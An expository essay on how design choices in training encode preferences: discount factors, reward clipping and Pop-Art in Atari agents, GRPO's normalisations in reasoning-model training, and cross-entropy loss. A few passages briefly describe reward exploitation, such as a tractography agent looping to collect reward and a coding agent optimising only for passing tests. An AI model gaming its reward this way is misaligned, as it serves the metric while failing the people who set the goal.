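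In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", although he used a discount rate in some of his calculations. The objection is strongest when the later benefits go to different people. At a discount rate of 3% a year, γ is about 0.97, and one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now.

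Ramsey seems to have discounted the distant future himself in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the public one. A person can prefer an earlier treat out of impatience without wronging anyone, but a government needs a better reason to give later generations less weight.

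### What Koopmans's axioms require

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, offered what looked like such a reason. He considered plans for consumption that go on forever, and proved that a few simple postulates about their utility imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. Two of his postulates are technical. Small changes to a plan have to make small changes to its utility, and there has to be a best plan and a worst one. The other three are:

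- Sensitivity. What happens in the first period makes a difference.
- Independence. How a person trades today against tomorrow doesn't depend on what happens in other periods.
- Stationarity. If two plans begin with the same day, removing that day and moving everything else forward doesn't change which plan is better.

These assumptions lead to discounting, which is easiest to see if utility is a weighted sum over days. Suppose a better dinner today adds 1 to the total. If a better dinner on every later day also added 1, then better dinners forever would add an infinite amount, and utility could have no finite maximum. The additions must therefore shrink, and stationarity makes them shrink by the same factor, γ, each day.

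Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found that the original axioms had the unintended implication that utility can't grow without limit. They removed this implication but kept independence and stationarity. They call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, since researchers use it both to justify the model and to refute it.

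Independence is also implausible as a description of how people choose. Frederick and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, a person's choice between Italian and Thai food tonight can't depend on what they ate last night. They add that Koopmans, like Samuelson, did not argue that the model was psychologically or morally plausible. He wanted to show that impatience follows logically in certain circumstances. Because one of those circumstances is an endless future, his theorem gives no reason to discount the results of a project that ends in ten years.

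### Finite sums and steady convergence

Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same formula for mathematical reasons. A system that cools a data centre has no last day, so its total reward may be infinite whether it works well or badly. With γ below 1 and rewards of at most R per step, the total can't exceed

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

Discounting also guarantees that the standard way of learning converges. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of the total discounted reward available from each state s. It repeatedly replaces that estimate with the best sum it can find of an immediate reward and the discounted estimate for the next state, s′:

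V(s) ← maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)].

The true values satisfy this equation exactly. If every estimate is within D of its true value, one round of updates brings every estimate within γD, because the immediate reward is known and γ multiplies the error in V(s′). A more patient system, with γ closer to 1, therefore needs more computing. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error takes 22 rounds with γ = 0.9, 230 with γ = 0.99, and about 2,300 with γ = 0.999. With γ = 1, this bound no longer guarantees any reduction.

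Robot-planning software usually keeps the sums finite without discounting, by adding up costs only until the robot reaches its goal. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prefer this approach because it preserves the real costs, such as time or energy. They call the discount factor arbitrary, with little meaning in engineering, and work out conditions under which it makes a robot fail to reach its goal.

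Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of 1 for each step it waits and a penalty of 50 for taking the only route to its goal. Without discounting, the total penalty for waiting forever is infinite, so the robot sets off. With γ = 0.9, that total is only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot never moves. With γ = 0.99, it is 100, so the robot sets off.

### The effective horizon

The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so a discounted system gives the whole future as much weight as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps. Researchers call this number the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight soon becomes tiny. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away must be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to carry equal weight.

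Small changes in γ can therefore reverse a decision. Suppose a system can choose between 10 points in 20 steps and 20 points in 100 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value of 10 points in 20 steps | Value of 20 points in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 8.18 | 7.32 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 9.05 | 12.12 |

The system takes the 10 points when γ = 0.99 and waits for the 20 when γ = 0.995. The 20 points come 80 steps later than the 10, so the choice switches where γ⁸⁰ = 1/2, at a γ of about 0.9914. Few designers could say whether their own preferences correspond to a γ above or below that value.

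As γ rises, the best option can change and then change back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how strongly behaviour depends on γ by describing a fork where left is best for very low and very high values of γ and right is best for those in between. This would happen if the left branch gave 5 points now and 30 more in 100 steps, and the right branch gave 10 points in 10 steps. Left is better with γ = 0.9, right with 0.95, and left again with 0.99.

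One advantage of constant discounting is that it keeps a system's choices consistent over time. In the example with 10 and 20 points, only the 80-step gap between the rewards matters, so the system makes the same choice whether the first reward is 20 steps away or 1,020. Other rules lack this property. If the weight of a reward t steps away were 1/(1 + 0.05t), a system would plan to wait for the 20 points when the first reward was 1,020 steps away, then switch to taking the 10 points when it was only 20 steps away. Fievet credits Samuelson with noticing, decades before the formal proofs, that a constant rate prevents such reversals.

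A constant discount is also exactly right for a system that has a fixed chance of being switched off at each step. If that chance is 1%, a reward 100 steps away arrives only 37% of the time, which is the weight that γ = 0.99 gives it. In that case γ is a measurable fact about the world rather than a preference, though engineers seldom choose it by measuring.

### Steps and seconds

The effective horizon is a number of steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the system acts. With γ = 0.99, an insulin pump that acts every five minutes has a horizon of about eight hours. A car that makes ten decisions a second has a horizon of ten seconds, and a crash one minute ahead counts for 0.2% of its full penalty. If an engineer upgrades the car to a hundred decisions a second without changing γ, the horizon falls to one second. Keeping it at ten seconds would require raising γ to about 0.999.

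Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to the difference between annual and monthly interest rates. He also notes how sensitive the totals are to γ. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

OpenAI faced this problem with OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The system chose an action about 7.5 times a second. In 2018 OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which increased the time it takes a reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. A game lasts about 45 minutes, so even with the higher γ, a win at the end had only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start. The designers also rewarded intermediate achievements, such as killing opponents, so that some rewards came sooner. Raising γ was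 one of many design choices, so the victory doesn't show how much it helped.

A horizon that is too short can also make a system stop looking for information too early. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values learning about its situation. With γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about six observations in a diagnosis task and two in a gambling task. With γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the gambling task. Its advantage was similar without discounting. In a third, simpler task, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time whatever the discount factor.

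### Why a shorter horizon can work better

Designers often set γ below the value that reflects their real preferences, because the system then performs better even when judged by those preferences. This happens mainly because a system with little data makes large errors about the distant future.

Suppose a system can take 1 point now or gamble on 8 points in ten steps. The designer's true discount factor is 0.99 and the gamble succeeds 10% of the time, so the gamble is worth 0.1 × 8 × 0.904 = 0.72 and the system should take the point. But the system has to estimate the success rate from five tries. If it plans with γ = 0.99, one success is enough to make the gamble look better, and the chance of at least one is 41%. Planning with γ = 0.9 raises the requirement to two successes, and the chance of at least two is 8%.

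The lower γ works here because it gives delayed rewards less weight, but that is a mistake when the rewards are real. If the gamble succeeds half the time, the system should take it, and planning with γ = 0.9 then leads to the wrong choice 19% of the time, compared with 3% for γ = 0.99. More data also weakens the case for a low γ. With 500 tries and a true success rate of 20%, planning with γ = 0.99 almost always leads to the right choice, while planning with γ = 0.9 almost always leads to the wrong one.

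Nan Jiang and colleagues gave a general account of this trade-off in 2015. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the number of policies that could be optimal, depending on the system's model of its environment, grows with γ. When γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, and there is just one such policy. With ten states and two actions in each, a γ close to 1 can allow as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A system with few observations and many candidate policies can easily overfit by picking one that suits chance patterns in its data. In Jiang's experiments, intermediate values of γ did best, and the best value rose as the system's model became more accurate.

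Jiang's upper bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first covers the rewards that the planner ignores. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the true γ is 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9, this part is 100 − 10 = 90. The second covers errors in the model, and it grows with the planner's γ but vanishes as data accumulate. *POMRL* (2022) finds the same pattern in systems that learn a series of related tasks. The best planning horizon for these systems is longer when they have more data per task or when they start with better knowledge of how the environment works.

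Ron Amit, Ron Meir and Kamil Ciosek proved in a 2020 paper that, for several standard learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping the true γ and adding a penalty term to the training loss. Statisticians use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. The paper's experiments suggested that the benefit of lowering γ depends heavily on the data, including how much there is and which states it covers.

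These results are a good defence of low discount factors in training, and they limit what anyone can infer from a published γ. A γ of 0.9 may mean that the designers don't care about the distant future, or that they care but don't trust their estimates of it. But the defence requires the designers to test the system on their real preferences. If they also evaluate it with γ = 0.9, they won't notice how much the short horizon worsens results by those preferences.

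In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) trained agents to trace nerve fibres through brain scans. Each step earns up to 1 point for following the local fibre direction smoothly. The researchers trained about 7,400 models and chose γ, along with other settings, using a separate test: how many of the traced fibres connected regions that really are connected, which the reward does not measure.

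A reward like this can encourage an agent to loop around instead of finishing. Suppose that entering the grey matter where a fibre ends earns 1 point and stops the trace, while curving away earns nothing at first and then 1 point for each of the next 50 steps. Curving away is worth about 9 points with γ = 0.9, but only 0.67 with γ = 0.4. A low γ therefore removes the incentive to loop without correcting the reward. Théberge and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for reaching grey matter, a more direct remedy that they hoped would reduce broken and looping traces.

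### Naik's case against discounting

The defence above assumes that a true discount factor exists. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting makes no sense as a goal for large systems whose tasks have no natural end.

Researchers usually call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists if the system can choose its action in each state separately. But large systems use neural networks, which can't represent every policy. Suppose a warehouse robot's network can't tell two junctions apart, so the robot has to turn the same way at both. Turning left is worth 10 at the first junction and 2 at the second, while turning right is worth 4 and 6. Neither choice is better at both junctions, so someone has to decide how much each junction matters in order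 to rank them.

One option is to count only the state where the robot starts. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the beginning of a long life, since the robot may never return there. It seems more natural to weight each state by how often the robot visits it. But then the discount factor drops out. If a policy earns an average of r̄ per step in the long run, and the starting state is drawn according to how often that policy visits each one, the expected reward is r̄ at every later step too. The average discounted value is therefore

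r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ),

and the policy with the highest average reward comes first whatever γ is.

Standard algorithms, however, choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising this average, so γ still affects what they do. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between 1 point immediately and 2 points after a delay. Suppose each option takes five steps and then returns the system to the same choice, with the 1 point arriving on the first step and the 2 points on the fifth. If γ is below 0.841, the system always takes the single point and earns half of what it could.

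Raising γ would fix this example. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, discounting leads to the highest average reward once γ is above some threshold. But that threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly, with methods researchers have been developing since the 1990s.

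Their title overstates the case, because discounted value from the starting state is a well-defined objective, which they reject because of what it favours. Average reward is also questionable, because it gives no weight to anything that happens only once. A system that burns down the warehouse in its first week and then runs the new one perfectly has the same long-run average as one that never started a fire. For a system that will run for years and can't do irreversible damage, average reward is probably the better choice.

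### A discount that depends on the situation

Pitis instead asks which kinds of discounting a rational agent could have. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Walking forever is worth 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle one and 50 on the high one.

Nothing about these preferences looks irrational, but Pitis shows that no fixed γ can represent them together with some reasonable values for jumping. Suppose that jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 immediately and 70 after one more step. The reward for that extra step must then be 70 − 80γ, which makes walking on the middle path forever worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). Suppose also that leaving the high path is worth 70 immediately and 60 after one more step. Walking there forever is then worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). The difference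 between the two is

(10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10,

so the middle path comes out 10 points better than the high one for every γ, when it should be 50 points worse.

A discount that varies by path solves the problem. On the middle path, a reward of 0 per step and a discount of 0.875 give the right values, since 0.875 × 80 = 70. On the high path, a reward of 25 per step and a discount of 0.5 also give the right values, since 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

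Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The others require the agent to ignore actions it will never have occasion to take, to stick to its plans when it reaches the next step, and to care less and less about what happens after a sufficiently distant date. Together they imply

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′)],

where U is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, and Γ is a discount that can depend on both s and a. Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. A constant γ satisfies the axioms but doesn't follow from them.

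Pitis proves that with any constant γ below 1, a designer can still choose rewards that rank the best policy first and give it the correct utility. But other policies may be ranked wrongly, as the middle and high paths are. This matters because real systems rarely find the best policy, and training may then push them towards the worse of two imperfect ones. The more general formula is also hard to use in practice, because designers already struggle to choose one discount factor, and Pitis offers no easy way to find out what someone's Γ is for every state and action.

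### Language models and long tasks

Most published methods for training language models by reinforcement learning do not use discounting. OpenAI applied no discount when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The method used to train DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, R1, has no discount factor and gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same credit for the final result. The leading companies reveal little about how they train their newest models, so their current settings may differ.

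A language model's answer always ends, so the sum of its rewards is finite without a discount. The reward usually comes at the end, so a γ below 1 would penalise longer reasoning. With γ = 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth 0.135 after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A guess after 100 tokens with a 25% chance of being right would be worth 0.226 on average, so the model would learn to guess. If wrong answers had a negative reward, the model would also learn to delay giving them.

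With γ = 1, however, a correct answer after 50,000 tokens is worth as much as one after 500. The extra computation costs money, so designers restore a preference for earlier answers through length limits or penalties.

For an agent that works on a task for hours, the effect of a discount factor depends on what counts as a step. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and writes 500 tokens for each. When the agent starts, the final reward counts for about 14% of its full value if γ is 0.999 per action, but less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of it if γ is 0.999 per token.

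Setting γ to 1 avoids this problem but still encodes a preference about time, because everything up to the end of the training episode has full weight and everything afterwards has none. An agent rewarded when a program passes its tests has no incentive to make the code easy for others to maintain next year, unless the graders check for that. If a company wants an agent to manage a warehouse or an inbox indefinitely, there is no final result to reward. Its designers then have to discount, maximise average reward or divide the work into episodes, and each choice leads the agent to neglect something different.

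## Rescaled rewards in game-playing agents and reasoning models

Besides discounting later rewards, designers often rescale rewards according to their size, usually to keep training stable. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change any trade-offs, but two widely used methods rescaled some rewards more than others, which changed what the systems learned to do.

### One learning rate for every game

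In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DQN, a neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari video games. They wanted to use one algorithm with the same settings for every game. This made it hard to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each error moves the network's weights, because games score on different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth up to 1,600.

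*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why this difference in rewards has an even larger effect on training. The network learns to predict future reward by reducing its squared error. The update to its lower layers is proportional to the error multiplied by the weights of the final layer. Both grow in proportion to the rewards, so rewards ten times as large lead to updates a hundred times as large. A learning rate that suits Pong could therefore ruin the network's training in Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards are much larger, and a rate low enough for that game would teach it almost nothing in Pong.

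Mnih's team solved this by clipping rewards, replacing every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. This changed nothing in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it made a ghost and a pellet worth the same, so the agent maximised how often it scored instead of how many points it scored. Suppose an agent has time to reach either five pellets, worth 125 points in total, or one ghost worth 1,600. After clipping, it receives 5 for the pellets and 1 for the ghost, so it learns to go for the pellets.

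If all of a game's rewards had been divided by the largest one, a ghost would still have been worth 64 pellets. But a general algorithm has no access to the largest reward in advance, and the totals it has to predict change as its play improves.

### Removing the clip

Van Hasselt's team developed a method called Pop-Art that finds the right scale during training. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the totals, Y, that the network has to predict, and trains the network on

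(Y − μ)/σ.

An output of n then stands for a prediction of σn + μ points. Changing μ and σ would change the meaning of every output, so Pop-Art adjusts the final layer at the same time to cancel the effect. Suppose μ is 5 and σ is 10, so an output of 2 stands for 25 points. If some large rewards raise μ to 15 and σ to 20, Pop-Art changes the output to 0.5, which still stands for 25. The same μ and σ apply to every action, so the ranking of actions doesn't change either.

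The team trained an improved version of DQN on 57 games with raw rewards, clipped rewards, and raw rewards plus Pop-Art. Across 95% of the games, the typical size of an update varied by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art. Clipping was meant to make update sizes more similar across games, and Pop-Art did this better.

The effect on play was much less uniform. The table shows some of the average scores in the original, unclipped points.

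| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards got no more reward for eating a ghost than for eating a pellet. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose by 83%. But in Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent did worse than random play. Overall, it did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. Measured as a percentage of the gap between random and human play, the average change was +34 points, mostly because of a few very large gains, while the median change was only +0.4.

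Van Hasselt and colleagues explain why, in Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent trained on the real score got a lower score than the agent trained on clipped rewards. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, another convenient default, so rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away hardly counted, and the Pop-Art agent had little reason to avoid dangers further ahead. In this game, clipping partly made up for the short horizon.

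Clipping also suits many Atari games because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes, their design favours collecting many rewards regardless of size. In the paper's tests, clipping produced a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. This is a good defence of clipping in Atari, but it depends on the design of the games. Clipping a trader's profits and losses, for example, would make losing a dollar count as much as losing her house.

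Designers no longer need clipping to train one agent on many games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent trained on all 57 games at once. Using Pop-Art, the agent reached a median score of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with raw rewards. A comparable agent without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and was close to 0% with raw rewards.

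Pop-Art has limits too. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on a simple game called Catch, with every reward multiplied by the same number. When that number was 1,000, a standard agent scored about 0.002 and the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When it was 0.001, neither agent did much better than random play. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves every preference, but it can stop a system from learning to act on those preferences.

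### How GRPO scores an answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they give an answer. Many developers train them with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its R1 model. For each question, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight or more.
2. A program gives each answer a reward R of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
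3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from R and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's score, A.
4. GRPO divides A by the number of tokens in the answer and gives each token an equal share. Training makes tokens with a positive share more likely and tokens with a negative share less likely. (A separate rule limits how far one update can change a token's probability.)

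The older standard method, PPO, uses a second neural network to estimate how well an answer is going. Training that network takes a lot of compute, and GRPO avoids this by comparing each answer with the rest of its group.

Subtracting the average reward makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change what the model learns to do. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so training can't make every answer more likely at once, and subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on the average update. The two divisions do change the goal, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified both of their effects.

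### Dividing by length

If four of eight answers are right, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

The total is 1 in both cases, but the effect on an answer's probability depends on the weight of each token. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. To discourage two wrong answers equally, training has to give every token in both of them the same weight. GRPO gives the longer answer's tokens a tenth of the weight, so in effect it treats that answer as a tenth as bad. The same division means that a right answer of 100 tokens gets ten times as much credit as one of 1,000. The implied preference is for right answers to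 be short and wrong answers to be long.

Few people would want the second half of that preference, and apparently nobody chose it deliberately. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this step. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Pretraining text is packed into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant, which makes the calculation more stable and changes nothing else. Answers to questions vary in length, so dividing by length changes what the model is trained to do.

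Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths problems using each version. At first, answers became longer under both versions as the rewards rose. After the rewards began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter.

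DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote steadily longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may have caused some of the growth. They also found that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before this training.

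Their paper also reports a score of 43.3%, or 13 of 30 problems, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), after 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors. That was a record for a model with 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't measure the benefit of the correction, because the recipe also depended on a base model trained for maths, a set of questions and a prompt format. Before any reinforcement learning, the same base model averaged 0% on five benchmarks with one prompt format and 38% with no format.

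### Dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If a fraction p of the answers to a question are right, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)).

GRPO divides the scores on each question by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO doubles the scores. For a question that the model gets right 1% or 99% of the time, it is about 0.1, so GRPO multiplies the scores by about ten.

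*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out how this affects the training objective. With very large groups, and ignoring response length, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p, the model's success rate, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The table compares three improvements of one percentage point.

| Success rate on a question | Gain under Dr. GRPO | Gain under GRPO |
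|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| From 50% to 51% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| From 98% to 99% | 0.010 | 0.083 |

Under GRPO, one more success per hundred tries counts about four times as much on a very hard or very easy question as on one the model answers correctly about half the time. Some users might want this, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, which matters a lot to anyone who relies on the answers. But a student who wants help with as many problems as possible would prefer the plain success rate.

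Questions of medium difficulty still have the largest effect on the model, because they produce many right and many wrong answers. A question with a 50% success rate affects the model about five times as much as one with a 1% success rate, compared with about 25 times as much without the division.

Groups used in practice are also too small for the full effect. In a group of eight answers, the most lopsided mix is one right and seven wrong, or the reverse. GRPO multiplies that group's scores by 3.0, compared with 2 for an evenly split group, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. With 64 answers, the ratio can reach 4 to 1.

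If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the question has no effect at all. This happens often. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets, and only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture. With a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. (Reward models trained on human preferences rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so they mostly avoid this problem.)

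Small groups also introduce an error, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. When the success rate is 1%, a right answer should score 9.95 after division by the standard deviation. But a group of eight that contains a right answer has an average reward of at least 0.125, so the right answer can score at most 2.65. Right answers to hard questions therefore get too little credit, and the division doesn't fix this.

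Dividing scores by their standard deviation is an old technique in reinforcement learning, and it doesn't have to favour some questions over others. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers usually calculate the standard deviation across a whole batch of questions. This rescales every score in the batch by the same factor, as with Pop-Art. GRPO is biased because it calculates the standard deviation separately for each question.

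### How large the effects are

Researchers disagree about how much the division by length matters. Mu and colleagues tested it while studying what models learn from right and wrong answers. They trained a small model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, using both standard GRPO and a version without the length bias. Removing the bias lowered accuracy on two maths benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

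The bias towards length should be strongest when a model trains only on wrong answers, because no right answers counteract it. Limiting such a model's answers to 8,192 tokens lowered its AIME score by 5.3 points under standard GRPO and by 4.9 points after the correction, so the division explains little of the model's reliance on long answers. But ordinary training uses both right and wrong answers, and these results mostly concern accuracy. Liu and colleagues had claimed only that the correction saves tokens, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

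Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, offer a more direct challenge in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They accept that the bias exists but consider it "not very significant" in GRPO, because right and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to each update. Suppose a group has two right answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The short right answer gains 0.01 per token and the short wrong one loses 0.01, while the long ones gain and lose 0.001. Overall, the model has no incentive to write longer or shorter answers.

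The cancellation fails if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Suppose right answers have 100 tokens and wrong ones 1,000. Treating every token equally would then strongly discourage long answers, and dividing by length would make that effect ten times weaker. The Meituan team did not test its judgement by removing the division from GRPO, so the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues remain the better evidence on this point.

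The Meituan team found a larger effect in a successor method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). GSPO limits how far an update can change the probability of a whole answer, rather than of each token. When an answer exceeds the limit, GSPO leaves it out of the update, and with the usual settings this happens more often to wrong answers. Right answers then dominate the update, and because dividing by length favours short right answers, the model's answers become shorter. In one experiment with a model that reads images as well as text, answers shrank sharply under GSPO but not under GRPO. They grew under GSPO when the training data also included problems that needed more complex reasoning.

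The team corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's loss by the answer's length. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the average answer grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens, and the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. The image-reading model averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for GSPO and 44.0% for GRPO. Removing the division by length made answers longer here, although it made them shorter in the experiments on GRPO.

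Neither longer nor shorter answers are always better. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models to write answers of different lengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000. As answers grew longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. A company that wants shorter or longer answers can add a penalty or bonus for length to the reward, where anyone can see and adjust it.

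In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth in length to giving every token in an answer the same score, whether or not it helped, combined with the division by length. Dr. GRPO removes the division but still gives every token the same score, and its answers stopped growing, which suggests that the division matters more.

### What current recipes do

Several recent recipes have changed the division by length. Nohara and colleagues base their training on one called DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so the wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens receive the same penalty per token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a related method called RLOO as the variants that developers are likely to encounter. It recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

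Dividing by the standard deviation is still common, and Meituan's corrected method keeps it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) omits the division, after finding that it changed GRPO's results by at most 9 points in one set of tests and made little difference in others.

Removing the divisions makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Without the division by length, an answer of 10,000 tokens can have a hundred times as much influence on an update as one of 100 tokens. A developer may reasonably accept some bias in exchange for steadier training if she checks the length of the wrong answers as well as the number of right ones.

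## Image classifiers that price every mistake alike

Image classifiers choose a name for a picture from a fixed list, and they usually treat all wrong names alike, although some are far worse than others. Designers usually evaluate a classifier by the share of pictures it labels wrongly, which is the average zero-one loss. They rarely train on that loss, and instead train the network to minimise cross-entropy and then have it name the class it gives the highest probability.

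### Why networks don't train on the error count

A neural network learns by gradient descent. At each step, a computer works out how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work when the loss is a count of errors, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Suppose a network looks at a picture of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 40% and "dog" 60%. A small change in the weights might raise the first figure to 41%, but the label is still "dog", so the slope of the count is zero. When the probability of "cat" passes 50%, the count suddenly drops by one.

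The same small change lowers the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 0.89. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct class, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is p − 1. Here the slope is −0.6, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Training can therefore use every picture to adjust the network in a useful direction, and the slope is steepest for the worst errors.

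For simple classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs, cross-entropy is also convex. Its surface is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill leads to the lowest point. By contrast, no known method can quickly find the weighted sum that makes the fewest errors for every large set of examples. For deep networks, cross-entropy is no longer convex, but its slopes are still smooth.

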